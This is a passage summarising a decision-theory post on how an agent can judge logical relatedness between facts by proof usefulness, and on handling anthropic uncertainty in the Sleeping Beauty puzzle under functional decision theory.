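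Another suggestion, which lets the agent keep all its knowledge, is to count two facts as related if a proof of one helps in writing a proof of the other. This works well for the digit of π. If the formulas in P and Q are provably equivalent, a proof that P answers 7 makes it much easier to prove that Q does, but doesn't help prove that S does, since that is already obvious. The measure therefore links P to Q and not to S, although all three have the same result. But a proof of either fact can help prove the other, so a further test has to determine the direction of the arrow between them.

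According to the post, several different graphs can fit the same pattern of independence, but real cases will hopefully be rich enough to rule out the wrong ones. One step of the final procedure also depends on intuition.

Another problem appears when an agent doesn't know how many copies of it there are. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, an experimenter wakes Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Many philosophers think that, on waking, she should consider tails twice as likely as heads. If she also counts herself as deciding for both wakings, as functional decision theory allows, she counts the second waking twice and bets on tails at odds of four to one instead of two to one.

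The post avoids this by preventing the agent from updating on the fact that it is awake. The drawback is that the agent must then treat a logical argument it works out internally differently from a result it reads off an external calculator. The post calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly but offers no better one.
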